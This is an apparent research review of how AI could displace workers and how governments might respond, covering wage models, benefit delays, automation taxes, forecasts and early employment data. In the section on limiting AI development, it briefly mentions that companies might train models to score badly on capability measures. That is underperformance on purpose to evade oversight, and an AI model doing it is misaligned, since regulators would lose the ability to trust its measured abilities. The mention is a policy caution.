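Falling pay could give some warning of job losses. Suppose AI-only call centres set the price of a call, and each copy of the AI costs $8 an hour and resolves two calls an hour. A call is then worth $4, and a human agent who resolves six an hour can earn $24. When the AI resolves four calls an hour, the agent's pay falls to $12. If agents refuse to work for less than $10 an hour, none of them lose their jobs until the AI passes 4.8 calls an hour, at which point they all do.

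AI agents still coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that doubling the number of agents on a task raises output by only 40% to 60%. They think these figures understate the value of AI teams, which can also finish sooner.

Firms in their model hire and dismiss people without delay. *Displacement Is Endogenous* includes the time it takes to find a job, in a simulation of 300 people and 25 firms. When AI workers become available at 70% of the human wage, unemployment first rises by about nine percentage points, then falls back to 4.1 points above its starting level as dismissed workers find other jobs and firms expand. About 94% of those dismissed eventually find work again, though not all of them keep it.

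| Simulated labour market | Rise in unemployment, percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI costs 70% of the human wage | 4.1 |
| AI costs the same as a person | 9.2 |
| AI costs 70%, and lower prices bring in few extra sales | 7.2 |
| AI costs 70%, and lower prices bring in many extra sales | 0.3 |
| AI costs 70%, and firms can't add or remove positions | 23.7 |

Cheaper AI displaces fewer people because it makes expansion profitable, and firms hire people for some of the new positions. When AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, but they expand less and fill many vacancies with AI.

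The simulation keeps wages fixed, so people can't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, and the results can't show how far pay would fall. It also describes a very weak labour market, in which about 28% of people would be unemployed even without AI. Its results are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

### What would happen in a transition of two to five years?

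Each model makes different parts of the economy adjust instantly.

| Model | What takes time | What is instant or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Building capital | Firms adopt AI at once, and workers change tasks at once |
| Restrepo | Expanding computing power | Firms adopt AI at once, and workers never learn new skills |
| Trammell | Nothing, since he compares the economy before and after | The whole path between the two |
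| Imas and colleagues | Nothing, since they compare levels of AI ability | Dates, retraining and the cost of reorganising |
| *Displacement Is Endogenous* | Finding jobs and adding positions | Wage changes and further improvement in AI |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse after three years. Average wages would probably take longer to collapse in practice, because firms would need time to adopt the AI, but the people displaced first could lose their wages sooner. In the model, they move straight into other tasks and earn the same as everyone else. In reality, they could spend years waiting to retrain, with no wage, while a shortage of qualified people kept pay high in the jobs they were trying to enter. Average pay among people with jobs could then rise even as total pay fell.

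Full automation within five years is also unlikely if robots take a decade or more to build in large numbers. The bout of automation fits that case better, with AI taking over office work quickly and people keeping much of the physical work. If AI took over half of today's human tasks in five years, capital would have to grow by about 12% a year to keep wages from falling. A shortage of chips could delay the fall. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, people keep doing a newly automatable task until firms have enough computing power to replace them. Wages decline as the chips arrive and recover once no one is left doing the task.

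Pay could differ widely between occupations in the meantime. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, wages in cognitive occupations grow more slowly than they would without AI, and wages in other occupations grow faster.

Sudden job losses could also still be years away. In *Organizing Intelligence*, all the specialists lose their jobs when AI's ability to coordinate passes a threshold, but reaching that threshold might take a month or ten years. Even then, customers may have years left on their contracts with human firms.

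Minimum wages would change the outcome too, by turning the fall in wages in Korinek and Suh's model into a loss of jobs. If an AI can do a job for $8 an hour and the legal minimum is $12, the worker can't compete by accepting $8.

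## Can governments respond in time, and would slowing automation help?

A government can help people who lose their jobs to AI, or it can slow the automation that displaces them. Both take time to arrange, and help that arrives after people have spent their savings may be of little use.

### How quickly did emergency benefits arrive in 2020?

The US response to job losses in the COVID-19 pandemic was one of the fastest responses to mass job loss in the country's history. Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, within weeks of the first large layoffs, and created three temporary, state-run unemployment programmes. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the average time states took to make their first payments.

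| Programme | Purpose | Days from law to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | Add $600 a week to people's benefits | 25 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Cover self-employed people and others outside the normal system | 38 |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | Pay up to 13 more weeks to people whose benefits had run out | 50 |

Individual states took from 3 to 111 days to pay their first claimant, and most people waited longer. The Century Foundation, a think tank, found that states had paid 14% of initial claims by the end of March, and only 47% of the 29.4 million claims from March and April by the end of April. Ohio took more than 70 days to process nearly half of its first payments, according to the federal Pandemic Response Accountability Committee.

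The backlog lasted for years. Route Fifty's *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020) reports that 44 states paid at least 90% of claims within three weeks before the pandemic, but none did by late 2020. In the 2023 fiscal year, states made 69.1% of first payments on time, still below the federal standard of 87%, according to the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025).

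New unemployment claims had risen to ten times their usual level within two or three weeks, and many states had outdated computer systems and too few staff. States with modern systems launched the new programmes "significantly faster", according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). In their haste, states also let through errors and fraud. Two fifths of the states that answered the auditors had skipped required checks against other records. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that improper unemployment payments rose from an estimated $8 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $78 billion in 2021.

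AI would probably produce fewer claims at once than the pandemic did, but claims offices would have to keep paying for much longer. New claims peaked at about 6.2 million a week in 2020. At the peak of Levy Yeyati's 2.2-year transition, employers would displace about 540,000 people a week in a workforce of 160 million, and claims offices might cope with that. The pandemic programmes ended in September 2021, and 20 states had already left the one for self-employed people. In a transition lasting several years, Congress would have to keep renewing the help, and it might agree less easily than in 2020, when the cause of the layoffs was not in dispute.

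### Is it faster to expand a programme than to create one?

Adding $600 to a weekly benefit was comparatively easy because states already knew whom to pay. Covering self-employed people required new application forms and eligibility rules, and a way to check the incomes of people without employers. But GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022) shows that states had a model to build on, because Congress based the programme on an existing benefit for people who lose work in hurricanes and other disasters. Most states began by paying everyone the minimum and corrected the amounts later. Without that model, the average could easily have exceeded 38 days.

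The 50-day figure doesn't fit this pattern, since it is for a simple extension of existing benefits. States may have left the extension until last because few of the newly unemployed had used up their regular benefits.

Expanding an existing programme reaches only the people already in it. In 2019, 28.1% of unemployed Americans received regular unemployment benefits, down from 54.6% in 1958. Those left out include many freelancers, people who have never had a steady job, and people who have been out of work for longer than regular benefits last, which is at most 26 weeks in most states. AI could push large numbers into all three groups. Freelance translators may lose their clients, graduates may never get a first job, and displaced clerks may wait years for a job in the sector that is still hiring.

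The United States did have a programme for workers displaced by one particular cause, foreign competition. *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) lists the main benefits of the programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), as paid training, up to 130 weeks of income support (counting ordinary unemployment benefits), and wage insurance for people over 50 who took a job at lower pay. The insurance paid half the difference between the old and new wage, up to $10,000 over two years.

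A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency had to file a petition for assistance. Federal officials then investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The programme served more than five million people from 1974 onwards, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program* (2025), but Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that TAA payments rose by less than a cent for each dollar of labour income lost to trade.

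The programme's legal authority expired on 1 July 2022, and the Department of Labor has been unable to certify new workers since. The House of Representatives had passed two larger bills that would have renewed it, but neither renewal became law. In the 2023 fiscal year the programme had 6,886 participants.

The cause of a job loss would be even harder to establish in a similar programme for AI. If an electricity supplier installs an AI phone system and dismisses 40 agents the next month, an investigator can see the connection. The connection is harder to see when an advertising agency closes because its clients now write their own copy with AI, and when a graduate can't find a job, there is no layoff to investigate. Governments could pay a benefit much faster if eligibility didn't depend on the cause, but it would also go to people whose job loss had nothing to do with AI.

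### How long does an AI law take?

Recent state laws on advanced AI took effect about one to two years after they were introduced as bills. California's SB 53 was one of the quickest. A senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months to get a law into effect.

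Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, but those audits don't begin until 2028.

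These laws mainly require a few large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of them provides money for displaced workers or restricts what employers automate. A law on how employers use AI would affect far more companies, so it might well take longer.

How much a delay matters depends on the speed of the transition. The table uses Levy Yeyati's adoption formula to show what share of workers would lose their jobs before a response took effect, assuming lawmakers start work on the first day.

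| Time to respond | 14.6-year transition | 4.4-year transition | 2.2-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days (first payments to the self-employed in 2020) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 12 months (SB 53) | 1.1% | 4.6% | 12.3% |
| 22 months (RAISE Act) | 2.2% | 10.9% | 25.0% |

In a workforce of 160 million, 25% is 40 million people. Lawmakers would probably not start responding immediately, because job losses would still look manageable at first.

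The technology can also change while a bill is going through. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI will be able to do tasks about 45 times as long after 22 months. A law that names particular abilities or uses could be out of date before it takes effect.

### Would governments have the money?

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood write for Brookings. They warn that job losses could strain public finances just when more people need help. State unemployment funds are also exposed because they rely on employer payroll taxes.

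The think tank ITIF (2026) disagrees. It calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in one year to push tax revenue below the previous year's level. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year. Even after that drop, ordinary economic growth would restore the lost revenue by the following year.

This is reassuring about a slow transition, but less so about a fast one. Suppose three quarters of revenue comes from taxes on labour income and the rest from taxes on capital income, and tax rates stay the same. If AI made the economy 20% larger while cutting labour's share from 57% to 40%, revenue would rise by about 5%. If labour's share fell to 30%, revenue would fall by about 4% despite the growth. ITIF's test also covers only revenue, and a government with flat revenue still has a problem if twice as many people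 need benefits.

The federal government could borrow to cover a temporary gap, as it did in 2020. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would require different taxes. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest relying more on consumption taxes at first. If autonomous AI systems later used up a growing share of resources themselves, taxing only human consumption might no longer raise enough, and governments might have to tax the AI systems directly.

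Most rich countries already have a value-added tax and could raise it. The United States has no federal one, so Congress would have to create it. For a government trying to respond within two years, whether a tax already exists could matter more than whether it is the best one in theory.

### Why might firms automate too quickly?

Slowing automation would give governments and workers more time, but it would also delay the benefits. Economists have therefore asked whether firms left to themselves would automate at the right speed. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms would automate too fast, even if society cared only about efficiency and not about inequality.

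Suppose a displaced call-centre agent can spend only $30,000 a year while she retrains, but expects to spend $45,000 a year once she has a new job. She would like to borrow against her future pay, but no bank will lend against a job she doesn't have yet. In the model's calibration, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends. A dollar is therefore worth 1.5 times as much to her now as it will be later, so she would need to gain $1,500 later to make up for losing $1,000 today.

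Automation often lowers the incomes of displaced workers first and makes the economy more productive later. Firms compare present costs with future profits using the market interest rate, which is about 2% in the model. That rate reflects the patience of people who have savings, so firms give too little weight to the losses of people who can't borrow. Each layoff also lengthens the queue for other job seekers, which is a separate problem.

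Beraja and Zorzi calculate the best tax on investment in automation, assuming the government can't give displaced workers enough money at the right time. If it could, there would be no reason to slow automation. They calibrate their model to the United States since 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs such as clerical and factory work.

| | No tax | Best tax |
|---|---|---|
| Time for automation to get halfway to its final level | 16 years | 22 years |
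| Welfare of workers in automated jobs, compared with other workers | 1.58% lower | 0.60% lower |

The tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade, and disappears by about year 25. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20%.

That gain is one twentieth the size of the one in the first version of the paper. In June 2022, Beraja and Zorzi reported a gain of about 4%, with automation taking at least twice as long as it would without a tax. The working paper's abstract still gives the 4% figure. The published version replaces it with the smaller gain but still supports slowing automation.

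The smaller gain stays between 0.19% and 0.29% when Beraja and Zorzi vary their assumptions about how much people have saved, how often they change occupation or how quickly machines wear out. They also find that the gain is larger when the wages of workers in automated occupations diverge from other workers' wages faster than they did after 1980. This finding is more relevant to AI, but they don't say how much larger the gain is.

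### How would a temporary tax work?

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy for a different reason. In their model, firms automate efficiently, but the costs fall on workers who happen to be in the wrong jobs. A temporary tax on the new technology keeps those workers' wages higher while they look for other work. If we leave out its effect on everyone else's wages, their formula for the best tax is

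tax rate = (*W* ÷ *M*) × (*V* − 1) × *e*

*W* is the total pay of workers still in the threatened jobs, and *M* is what firms spend on the technology replacing them. *V* is the value of an extra dollar to those workers relative to its value to the average person, and *e* is the percentage by which their wages fall when firms use 1% more of the technology.

Suppose workers in the threatened jobs earn $100 billion a year and firms spend $50 billion a year on automation, a ratio of 2. If an extra dollar is worth 20% more to these workers than to the average person, and 1% more automation lowers their wages by 0.2%, the best tax on automation is 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. Ten years later, half the workers may have left these jobs and spending on automation may have doubled. With the other values unchanged, the best tax is then 2%. It eventually falls to zero as the remaining workers leave.

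A small tax on automation does society little harm at first, because the projects it discourages were barely worth doing. It also raises money that the government can give back to people. Slower technological progress, by contrast, makes even the most valuable projects less productive and raises no revenue. In Lehr and Restrepo's simulation, halving the speed at which technology advanced would have reduced welfare by 0.42%, even with no tax on automation.

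The paper applies the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985. Only about 2.7% of affected workers moved to unaffected jobs each year, and their average income fell by 12% over 15 years. Without a tax, these workers ended up 1% to 3% worse off, while everyone else gained about 8%.

The best tax depends on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 7.5% to 10% during the first decade, while the detailed results give an initial range of 7% to 16%. In each case the rate declines over time. The tax improves affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points, which turns their loss into a gain, and reduces other workers' welfare by 1 to 2 points. If workers can save, the best policy blocks the technology almost completely for about five years, so that they can put money aside and start moving before it arrives.

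Two changes to the model weaken the case for the tax. If protecting old jobs makes workers less willing to leave them, the tax should end sooner, and in some versions it should eventually become a subsidy. The best tax is also smaller and shorter-lived once the model includes existing benefits and income taxes.

Other economists disagree about how long such a tax should last. As Lehr and Restrepo explain, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a robot tax should remain until the affected generation of workers retires, and then fall to zero. In that model younger people can choose other occupations, so they need no protection. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning see a reason for a permanent tax. If robots keep lowering pay at the bottom relative to pay at the top, taxing robots can reduce inequality in a way that income tax alone can't. But they also show that the best tax may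 shrink as automation spreads and inequality grows.

This disagreement matters more for AGI than for earlier machines. Guerreiro and colleagues' argument depends on young people being able to choose occupations that automation hasn't affected. If AI took over nearly all work, the next generation would have no such occupations to choose, and a tax designed to fade out with the current generation would no longer have a clear end date.

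### Would such a tax help in a transition of a few years?

These models describe changes that take decades. Six extra years is a modest delay when automation takes 16 years to get halfway, but it is longer than Levy Yeyati's entire 4.4-year transition. A tax that climbs to 7% over a decade would still be rising long after the layoffs had ended.

A tax of that size might also have almost no effect. Suppose an AI agent does a call-centre worker's job for $8 an hour and the worker earns $24. A 7% tax raises the AI's cost to $8.56, so the firm still replaces the worker. Even where the two cost almost the same, if the cost of AI labour halves every year, the tax delays the point at which AI becomes cheaper than a person by only about five weeks. A two-year delay would take a 300% tax. A tax that high would also block many valuable uses of AI, and the argument that the first few per cent cost society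 almost nothing would no longer apply.

The best evidence on a fast change comes from trade. Colombia removed most of its import barriers between 1990 and 1992, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate that affected workers moved to other industries at only about 3% a year. They calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level after ten years. The government's two-year schedule would have made sense only if workers had moved at 20% a year. This supports slowing a sudden shock when workers are slow to change industries. But Colombia only had to lower its existing tariffs more slowly, whereas a government facing AI would have to create a new tax and start collecting it.

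**Delayed benefits.** Slower automation also postpones cheaper services, better medicines and higher wages for people whose jobs are safe. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, total consumption rises by only 5.3% over the first 40 years, so a delay forgoes relatively little. If AGI raised output by 20% in a few years, each year of delay would lose far more. Building more machines can also help workers by keeping human labour scarce. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2025), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, find that workers benefit when the government lowers capital taxes during automation. But workers gain only 0.7%, compared with 21.6% for business owners, so the benefit to workers is a weak argument for the policy.

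**Foreign competition.** A tax on domestic AI services could send the work abroad, because an AI phone agent can run in any data centre, unlike a factory robot, which has to be in the factory it serves. A country could reduce this problem by taxing firms that use AI to serve customers there, wherever the AI runs. That might work for an electricity supplier, but a software company that sells worldwide would still lose business to untaxed rivals.

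A tax on computing power, or on the amount of text that models process, would fall equally on a doctor who uses a model to check a diagnosis and a firm that uses the same model after dismissing its clerks. Beraja and Zorzi suggest charging firms for the layoffs instead, through severance pay or higher payroll taxes. This targets displacement directly, but firms could avoid the charge by not replacing people who leave. They also note that governments could temporarily reduce existing tax breaks for automation, as South Korea has done. That would be quicker than designing a new tax.

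**Insurance.** If the government knew whom to pay, giving money directly to displaced workers would be better than taxing automation, because it would protect them while letting firms automate at full speed. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $19,000 for the average automated worker to help as much as their tax does. With a workforce of 107 million, as in 1980, the total is roughly $1.1 trillion. By the same calculation, TAA's 2022 budget would be worth only $27.6 billion if it continued indefinitely.

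Insurance looks more attractive if AI affects most workers. Lehr and Restrepo find little benefit from more generous general support, because routine automation harmed a minority and the support would weaken everyone else's incentive to work. If AI displaced a third of the workforce, much more of the money would reach people who needed it, and officials could spend less time deciding who qualified. The larger gains from AI would also make the support easier to pay for. So in a transition of two to five years, an insurance payment that states can already deliver seems more useful than a tax of a few per cent.

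### What could governments do about very fast change?

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

#### Plans that start automatically

Chan and colleagues recommend keeping emergency plans ready for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including one that disrupts the labour market. Such a plan could extend unemployment benefits as soon as an agreed indicator passed a threshold, without a new vote. The United States already does this on a small scale by adding weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rate gets high enough. In 2020, a ready-made model and modern computer systems both saved time, which also supports preparing in advance.

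The difficulty is choosing the indicator. Official job figures can look healthy while displaced people stop looking for work or accept lower pay. Measures of AI research would give an earlier warning, but they provide little information about jobs and are hard to estimate. METR's estimates for Anthropic vary so widely that a plan set to start when AI progress doubled might already have started, or might be far from starting, depending on which analysis officials used.

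Governments also lack much of the data. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules don't adequately cover how AI companies use AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. They want companies to give governments and independent auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and what is limiting its progress.

The harm from a false alarm would depend on the measure. If a government extends benefits six months too early, it spends money on people who are out of work anyway. If it halts AI development six months too early, it may delay useful technology and give other countries an advantage. It would make sense to set a low threshold for extending benefits and a much higher one for halting development.

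#### AI inside government

AI could help officials read claims, spot missing documents, draft rules and test how a new benefit would work. A shortage of staff was one of the main causes of the backlog in 2020, and AI could increase a claims office's capacity within days. Chan and colleagues recommend developing safe ways to use AI in policymaking before an emergency.

Mistakes could also spread much faster. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Today's AI is far more capable, but a fault in a single model could still affect every claim in a state. Appeals to a human would protect people only if there were enough staff to hear them quickly.

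Governments need the cooperation of many officials, who can refuse to carry out illegal orders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could therefore make it easier for a small group to seize power. They propose requiring government AI to follow the law, telling the public how it is meant to behave, and giving courts, legislatures and citizens their own AI to check what the government does.

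Even a perfectly reliable AI wouldn't remove the slowest steps. It could draft a benefits bill in an hour, but legislators would still have to agree on who pays. It could also design a nursing course in a day, but students would still need months of practice with patients.

#### Limits on the pace of AI development

Governments could also slow AI development itself. Chan and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, or making further development conditional on adequate safety measures. They also propose preparing ways to pause particular research projects in data centres and to verify international agreements.

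Limiting development avoids having to decide which uses count as automation, and it addresses risks that a tax on employers doesn't, such as losing control of AI. But in Lehr and Restrepo's model, slower progress reduces welfare while a temporary tax on use increases it, which suggests that protecting wages is not the strongest reason to limit development. The model leaves out safety risks and governments that can't react in time, so it doesn't show whether a limit is worthwhile overall.

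Enforcement would be difficult. Regulators would need a reliable measure of capability, and companies might hide progress or train models to score badly on it. A country that slowed down alone could fall behind its rivals, which is why Chan and colleagues strongly emphasise verification. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by holding back every company except a favoured one.

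A limit might do little for workers in the short term, because firms have not yet adopted much of what existing AI can do. If today's models could already answer most of a supplier's calls, the supplier could still replace its call agents during a two-year freeze on better models. A freeze would do more for people whose work AI can't yet do. It would give them two more years to save or retrain, and give states two more years to replace the computer systems that failed in 2020.

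## What do forecasters expect, and what do employment data show so far?

Most economists expect only moderate economic change by 2050, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The most detailed evidence of their views is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

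### What do economists forecast?

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can handle almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and it shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability, but nobody had to be using it.

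On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States if the rapid scenario comes true.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2030 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
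| Yearly growth, 2050 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

When economists were not asked to assume a particular scenario, they forecast economic growth of 2.5% in both 2030 and 2050. They expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, partly because the population is ageing.

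Economists put unemployment in the rapid scenario at only 6% in both years, compared with 5% otherwise. (AI experts expected 8% by 2050.) But with 55% participation and 6% unemployment, about 52% of adults would have a job in 2050, down from 60% in early 2025. Most of that fall would not show up in the unemployment rate. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, about 10 million people, to AI.

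Even the 2030 forecast could imply heavy job losses. Labour force participation is about 2.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, or about six million people. If 26% of displaced workers left the labour force, as in Levy Yeyati's 4.4-year transition, six million exits would imply about 23 million displaced workers in five years. That is 4.6 million a year, slightly above his model's standard capacity of 4.2 million. The number displaced could be much lower, since some of the six million might stop working because they had become richer.

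Economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

### Why don't they expect more?

Economists most often gave slow adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, rising to 62% in 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that they also mentioned bottlenecks, such as the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Other economists expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of the gains.

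Another part of the explanation is that economists expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force by 2050 in the rapid scenario. That growth would provide jobs for many displaced workers.

Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts much better than the 2050 ones. By 2050, AI would have been better than people at most tasks for twenty years and its use at work would have more than doubled, yet economists forecast growth only 0.2 percentage points higher than in 2030. A shrinking labour force explains some of why the increase is so small, since they expected growth in output per worker to rise from 3.2% to 4.0%. The AI experts' forecasts rise from 3.7% to 5.3%, which looks more like the effect of delayed adoption.

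Some economists may not have taken the scenario at face value. Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030. Asking them to assume rapid progress hardly changed the rankings, and the answers were unrelated to a standard measure of each occupation's exposure to AI. This is weak evidence, because each person ranked only ten of 43 occupation groups.

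The survey also prominently displayed historical data, which could have pulled forecasts towards past trends. In a separate survey in February 2026, respondents thought rapid progress was more likely but made similar economic forecasts. The economists' answers don't show how many considered that AI this capable, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

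The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite after dividing the variation in economists' forecasts into its sources. In the forecasts of 2030 growth, about 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach.

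The size of the forecasts explains much of this result. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of roughly 7% to 20%. Since they expected it to add about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. By contrast, the middle half of growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

If economists had expected rapid AI to bring 20% growth, the same disagreement about its likelihood would have changed their forecasts by more than two points. So the finding holds for these economists but might not for people who expect explosive growth. Two economists could also imagine quite different AI under the same label, and Karger and colleagues' method would count that difference as a disagreement about economics.

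### Which policies did economists think would help?

The survey also asked about six policies. The table gives economists' median estimates of each policy's effect in 2030, in percentage points, if AI progress is rapid.

| Policy | Yearly growth | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining support of up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.2 | +1 |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 |
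| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP on AI research and infrastructure | +0.2 | 0 |
| Tax on the electricity that heavy AI users consume | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 to +2 (depending on the scenario) |

Retraining was the most popular policy among economists, with 71.8% in favour. Only 13.7% supported the job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Unemployment benefits could still be useful despite the zeros, because their main purpose is to protect people's incomes. Accordingly, 62.3% of economists supported them.

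The retraining estimate looks optimistic. One percentage point of labour force participation is about 2.76 million people, and the main federal programme trains about 37,000 displaced workers a year. Even if every trainee would otherwise have left the labour force, the government would have to train almost 700,000 people a year for four years to raise participation by that much. Several economists in the survey doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid progress.

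### Are young people losing out already?

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American firms were hiring and dismissing few people in late 2026, and that no wave of AI layoffs had arrived.

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is among workers in their early twenties. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect, then compares employment in each group by age.

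Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown like the others. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they mainly work with it. Base pay barely diverged.

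Customer service, which includes call-centre work, follows the same pattern. Employment of customer service representatives has fallen noticeably among workers aged 22 to 30 since ChatGPT's release but grown among older ones, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month. Employment of home health aides, whose work is much less exposed to AI, has grown most among the youngest workers.

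Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore amount to about 0.9% of employment over three and a half years, or 0.25% a year, which is about a tenth of Levy Yeyati's standard capacity.

### Could something else explain the gap?

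Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, this time in firms they could follow from 2018.

| Adjusted for | Employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower |
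| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Education | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, but the result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the adjusted figure would be better. But language models are particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect.

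The gap also partly reflects the end of a boom. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the boom, but the remaining roughly 17 are harder to explain this way, because the decline continued for more than three years after the boom's gains were gone.

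A bigger doubt is that the employment gap for young workers is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients in the sample tend to be larger firms, so the pattern may be much weaker elsewhere. However, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that recent revisions to the survey explain part of the difference and that data from the Census Bureau broadly support the ADP pattern.

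AI only partly explains the timing of the decline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks other factors probably caused the earlier decline. That is plausible, since few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT within months of its release.

### What do other studies find?

Several studies find little or no effect. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. A review published by Brookings cites research by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less for workers in occupations exposed to AI than for others. The review also reports that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast since ChatGPT's release as it did in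 the early years of commercial computers and the internet.

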